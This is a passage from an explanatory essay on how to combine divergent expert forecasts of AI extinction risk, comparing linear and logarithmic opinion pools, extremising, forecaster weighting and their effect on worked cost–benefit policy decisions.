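ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = w₁ ln[p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] + … + wₙ ln[pₙ ÷ (1 − pₙ)].

With equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, as Samotsvety did with its members' answers. For example, the two sides' medians in the adversarial collaboration were 0.12% and 20%, or odds of 0.0012 and 0.25. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives odds of 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

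| Estimates for 2100 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, XPT: 0.38% and 3% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| Existential catastrophe, adversarial collaboration: 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |

The choice of pooling formula makes little difference to the XPT's figures but changes the adversarial collaboration's combined estimate sixfold. When the collaboration ended, every sceptic's estimate was 2% or lower and every concerned participant's was 2.4% or higher. The logarithmic pool falls within the sceptics' range and the linear pool within the concerned group's, so neither is a neutral midpoint.

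A similar gap appeared in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry to a contest on AI risk. Bates generated many synthetic forecasts of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI. The geometric mean of their odds gave a headline risk of 1.6%, while the ordinary average of the forecasts was 9.7%.

### New evidence and separate causes

The logarithmic pool has an advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% and a concerned participant at 20% both accept that a new finding is ten times likelier if the danger is real. A government could ask them to update their estimates and then pool the results, or it could update the figure it had already pooled:

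| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 36% | 53% |
| Logarithmic pool | 15% | 15% |

With the logarithmic pool, updating on the finding before or after combining the estimates gives the same result, because the finding adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, and so to the average. This property is called external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List warn that without it, someone could change the group's official probability by choosing when to release information.

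Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, doubt that this dependence on order is a serious fault in the linear pool. The concerned participant had considered the finding 2.8 times as likely as the sceptic had, and a forecaster who gave a higher probability to what happened should arguably have more influence afterwards. If the government raises that participant's weight from 50% to 73% after the finding, the linear pool gives 53% whether the forecasts are combined before or after they are updated.

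An advantage of the linear pool is that its probabilities for separate outcomes add up to its probability for the total. Suppose Ann gives a 10% chance of a catastrophic AI takeover and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe caused by terrorists using AI, while Ben gives the same two numbers the other way round. If only one of these can happen, both put the total risk at 10.1%. The linear pool gives 5.05% for each cause and 10.1% in total. The logarithmic pool gives about 1% for each cause, or 2% in total, even though pooling Ann's and Ben's totals directly gives 10.1%. A survey organiser who uses the logarithmic pool could therefore cut the published risk by about four-fifths just by asking about each cause separately.

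No formula has both advantages unless it gives one person all the weight. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites statisticians who think this matters little because a pooled probability isn't any one person's belief and doesn't have to behave like one.

### Which formula suits AI risk?

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that each formula is correct under particular conditions. Averaging probabilities is right if one of several models or experts is correct and nobody knows which. That could describe a dispute between people who expect success by default and people who expect failure by default. According to Dietrich and List, the logarithmic pool suits people who have the same information but interpret it differently. That also describes participants who had shared their evidence for eight weeks, so theory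 doesn't settle which formula to use here.

The formulas also treat extreme estimates differently. If the sceptic had said 0.0001%, the lowest answer in that group, the logarithmic pool would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.05%, while the linear pool would have stayed at about 10%. This sensitivity is desirable only if the sceptic can really tell 0.0001% from 0.1%.

High estimates can dominate the linear pool in the same way. In the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a commenter imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and another who puts it at one in ten. Their average is one in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. The logarithmic pool gives about one in 20 million.

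Another commenter replied with a case in which the tenth person is right. Ten people are asked how likely they are to catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine consider only its length and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The numbers are the same in both stories, so no formula that uses only the numbers can give the right answer to both.

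Random errors also bias the linear pool upwards when risks are small. A person who believes 0.1% can easily report a number several percentage points too high, but can't report one more than 0.1 points too low. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that such errors therefore push an average towards 50%. They don't affect the median in this way.

Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* also report that medians and averaged log-odds have done better than averaged probabilities on Metaculus's resolved questions. This is a good reason to prefer them for ordinary forecasts, but a weaker reason to prefer them for forecasts of extinction, where nobody can check whether the people with very low estimates were well informed or overconfident.

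### Extremising

Either average can understate what a group knows. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) repeats an example from Philip Tetlock in which ten advisers each tell President Obama that an attack on Osama bin Laden has a 70% chance of success. If they have all read the same briefing, Obama should believe 70%. But if each started at 50% and then saw independent evidence, he should multiply their odds. That gives odds of (7 ÷ 3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, a probability of 99.98%.

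Forecasters correct for this by extremising, which usually means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a number greater than 1 to push the probability away from 50%. Extremising improved accuracy in the IARPA tournament, where many forecasters worked with different information. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), teams of superforecasters often needed little or no extremising because their members already knew a lot and shared it.

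*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* applies extremising to AI timelines. It argues that if ten essays from different perspectives all gave a 20% chance of transformative AGI within 20 years, a reader might reduce the estimate to 10% or even 7%. But this assumes that the essays' writers started above 20%. As *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes, extremising should, strictly speaking, move a forecast away from the prior, which need not be 50%. If the writers had started at 5%, ten independent reasons to move up to 20% should push the combined estimate above 20%.

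The prior matters enormously for AI risk. If two forecasters have independent evidence and a shared prior π, Tammet and colleagues' formula for the combined odds is

odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π) ÷ π.

For estimates of 0.12% and 20%, it gives:

| Shared prior | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% |

If both forecasters started from a prior of 0.1%, even the sceptic has seen slight evidence of danger, so the combined probability is higher than either estimate. The combined probability is lower than either estimate if they started from 50%, because both have then seen strong evidence of safety.

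None of these answers works if the two sides have read the same arguments, because multiplying their odds would count the same evidence twice. If the dispute is about priors, there is also no single value of π to put in the formula. Dietrich and List suggest pooling the different priors and then adding each person's private evidence, but this requires knowing everyone's prior, and few people could say what they would have thought about AI risk before learning anything about AI.

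### Who gets how much weight?

If every forecaster counts equally, the combined estimate depends on how many people were recruited from each group. The XPT had 89 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists. If everyone in each group had given the group's median for extinction, the average across all 119 people would be about 1.04%. Giving the two groups equal weight would produce 1.69% from the same forecasts.

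Organisers can instead give more weight to people with better records. Counting the experts' success on the XPT's AI questions as one surprise raised their weight to 74% and the linear pool, a weighted average of the extinction forecasts, to 2.3%. Part of the dispute between the two sides is whether accuracy in forecasting AI test results deserves weight on a question about extinction.

Dietrich and List show that giving people more weight on their own subjects can make the linear pool inconsistent. For example, experts might put the risk of extinction at 3% from AI and 3% from everything else, while superforecasters say 0.4% and 0.6%. If the experts get 80% of the weight on AI and 50% on everything else, the pooled risks are 2.48% and 1.8%, which add up to 4.28%. Pooling the two groups' totals of 6% and 1% with equal weights gives 3.5% instead.

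Anyone combining the estimates has to choose whose to include before deciding how to weight them. Dietrich and List distinguish between pooling that aims to represent a group fairly and pooling that aims to be accurate. A public body might want economists, safety researchers and superforecasters to have equal influence because all have a stake in the policy. That is a reasonable political choice, but it is no reason to think the resulting probability is the most accurate.

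### One number or the whole range?

Officials can put a single number into a cost–benefit calculation, compare it with estimates of other risks and see whether it has changed since last year. Without an official figure, they may pick the expert they already agree with.

But a single number can also hide the most important finding, which is how much the forecasters disagree. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for combining experts' beliefs in medical research, measures the overlap between two experts' probability distributions from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), and advises reporting the disagreement separately when the overlap is low. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration finished with ranges that didn't overlap, and a reader who saw only "10%" wouldn't know that half the participants put the risk at 2% or less. Bates also preferred to publish the whole distribution, which suggested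 that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%.

One compromise is to publish a range, such as 0.12% to 20%. Elkin and Pettigrew show that a range avoids the linear pool's problem with new evidence. In the earlier example, the range becomes 1.2% to 71% whether the group updates before or after combining its estimates. But one unusual answer can make a range too wide to be useful. If the range here used individual answers instead of medians, it would run from 0.0001% to 55%.

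Publishing a pooled figure can also change the next round of forecasts, because people tend to anchor on a number they have just seen. Suppose that after reading "10%", the sceptic and the concerned participant each move a quarter of the way towards it. Their estimates become 2.6% and 17.5%, and the ratio of their odds falls from 208 to 8, although neither has learned anything about AI. The forecasters would appear to be converging on a stable linear pool of 10%. Organisers can reduce this effect by collecting new forecasts before showing anyone the pool, much as Metaculus hides its Community Prediction when a question opens.

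### When the pooled figure changes the decision

Suppose a government counts an existential catastrophe as a loss of $1,000 trillion and is considering programmes that would each cut the risk by a tenth. A programme is then worth $100 trillion multiplied by the probability of catastrophe. The table shows which programmes are worth their cost:

| Cost of programme | Sceptics (0.12%) | Logarithmic pool (1.7%) | Linear pool (10.1%) | Concerned group (20%) |
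|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $5 trillion | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| $30 trillion | No | No | No | No |

The government can fund the cheapest programme and reject the most expensive one without deciding who is right. Whether it should fund the $5 trillion programme depends on the pooled estimate, and therefore on the formula used to calculate it. With the XPT's estimates of 0.38% and 3%, the choice between the two formulas would change the decision only for programmes costing between $1.07 trillion and $1.69 trillion.

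There is a good argument for using the linear pool in a decision like this. If the government thinks each side is equally likely to be right, the programme's expected value is the average of $0.12 trillion and $20 trillion, which is what the linear pool gives. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the same point about decisions in general. But a government that thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right should use a probability of 2.1%, and would reject the $5 trillion programme.

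The example assumes that everyone agrees on the size of the loss and on how well the programmes work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that, in practice, two officials can accept the same forecast and still choose differently because they have different values or constraints. It recommends planning for several plausible scenarios, as defence planners do, and finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values instead of pressing them for a consensus. It also suggests agreeing in advance which events would trigger a review, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. A government could fund the $0.1 trillion programme now and reconsider the $5 trillion one if such an event occurs.
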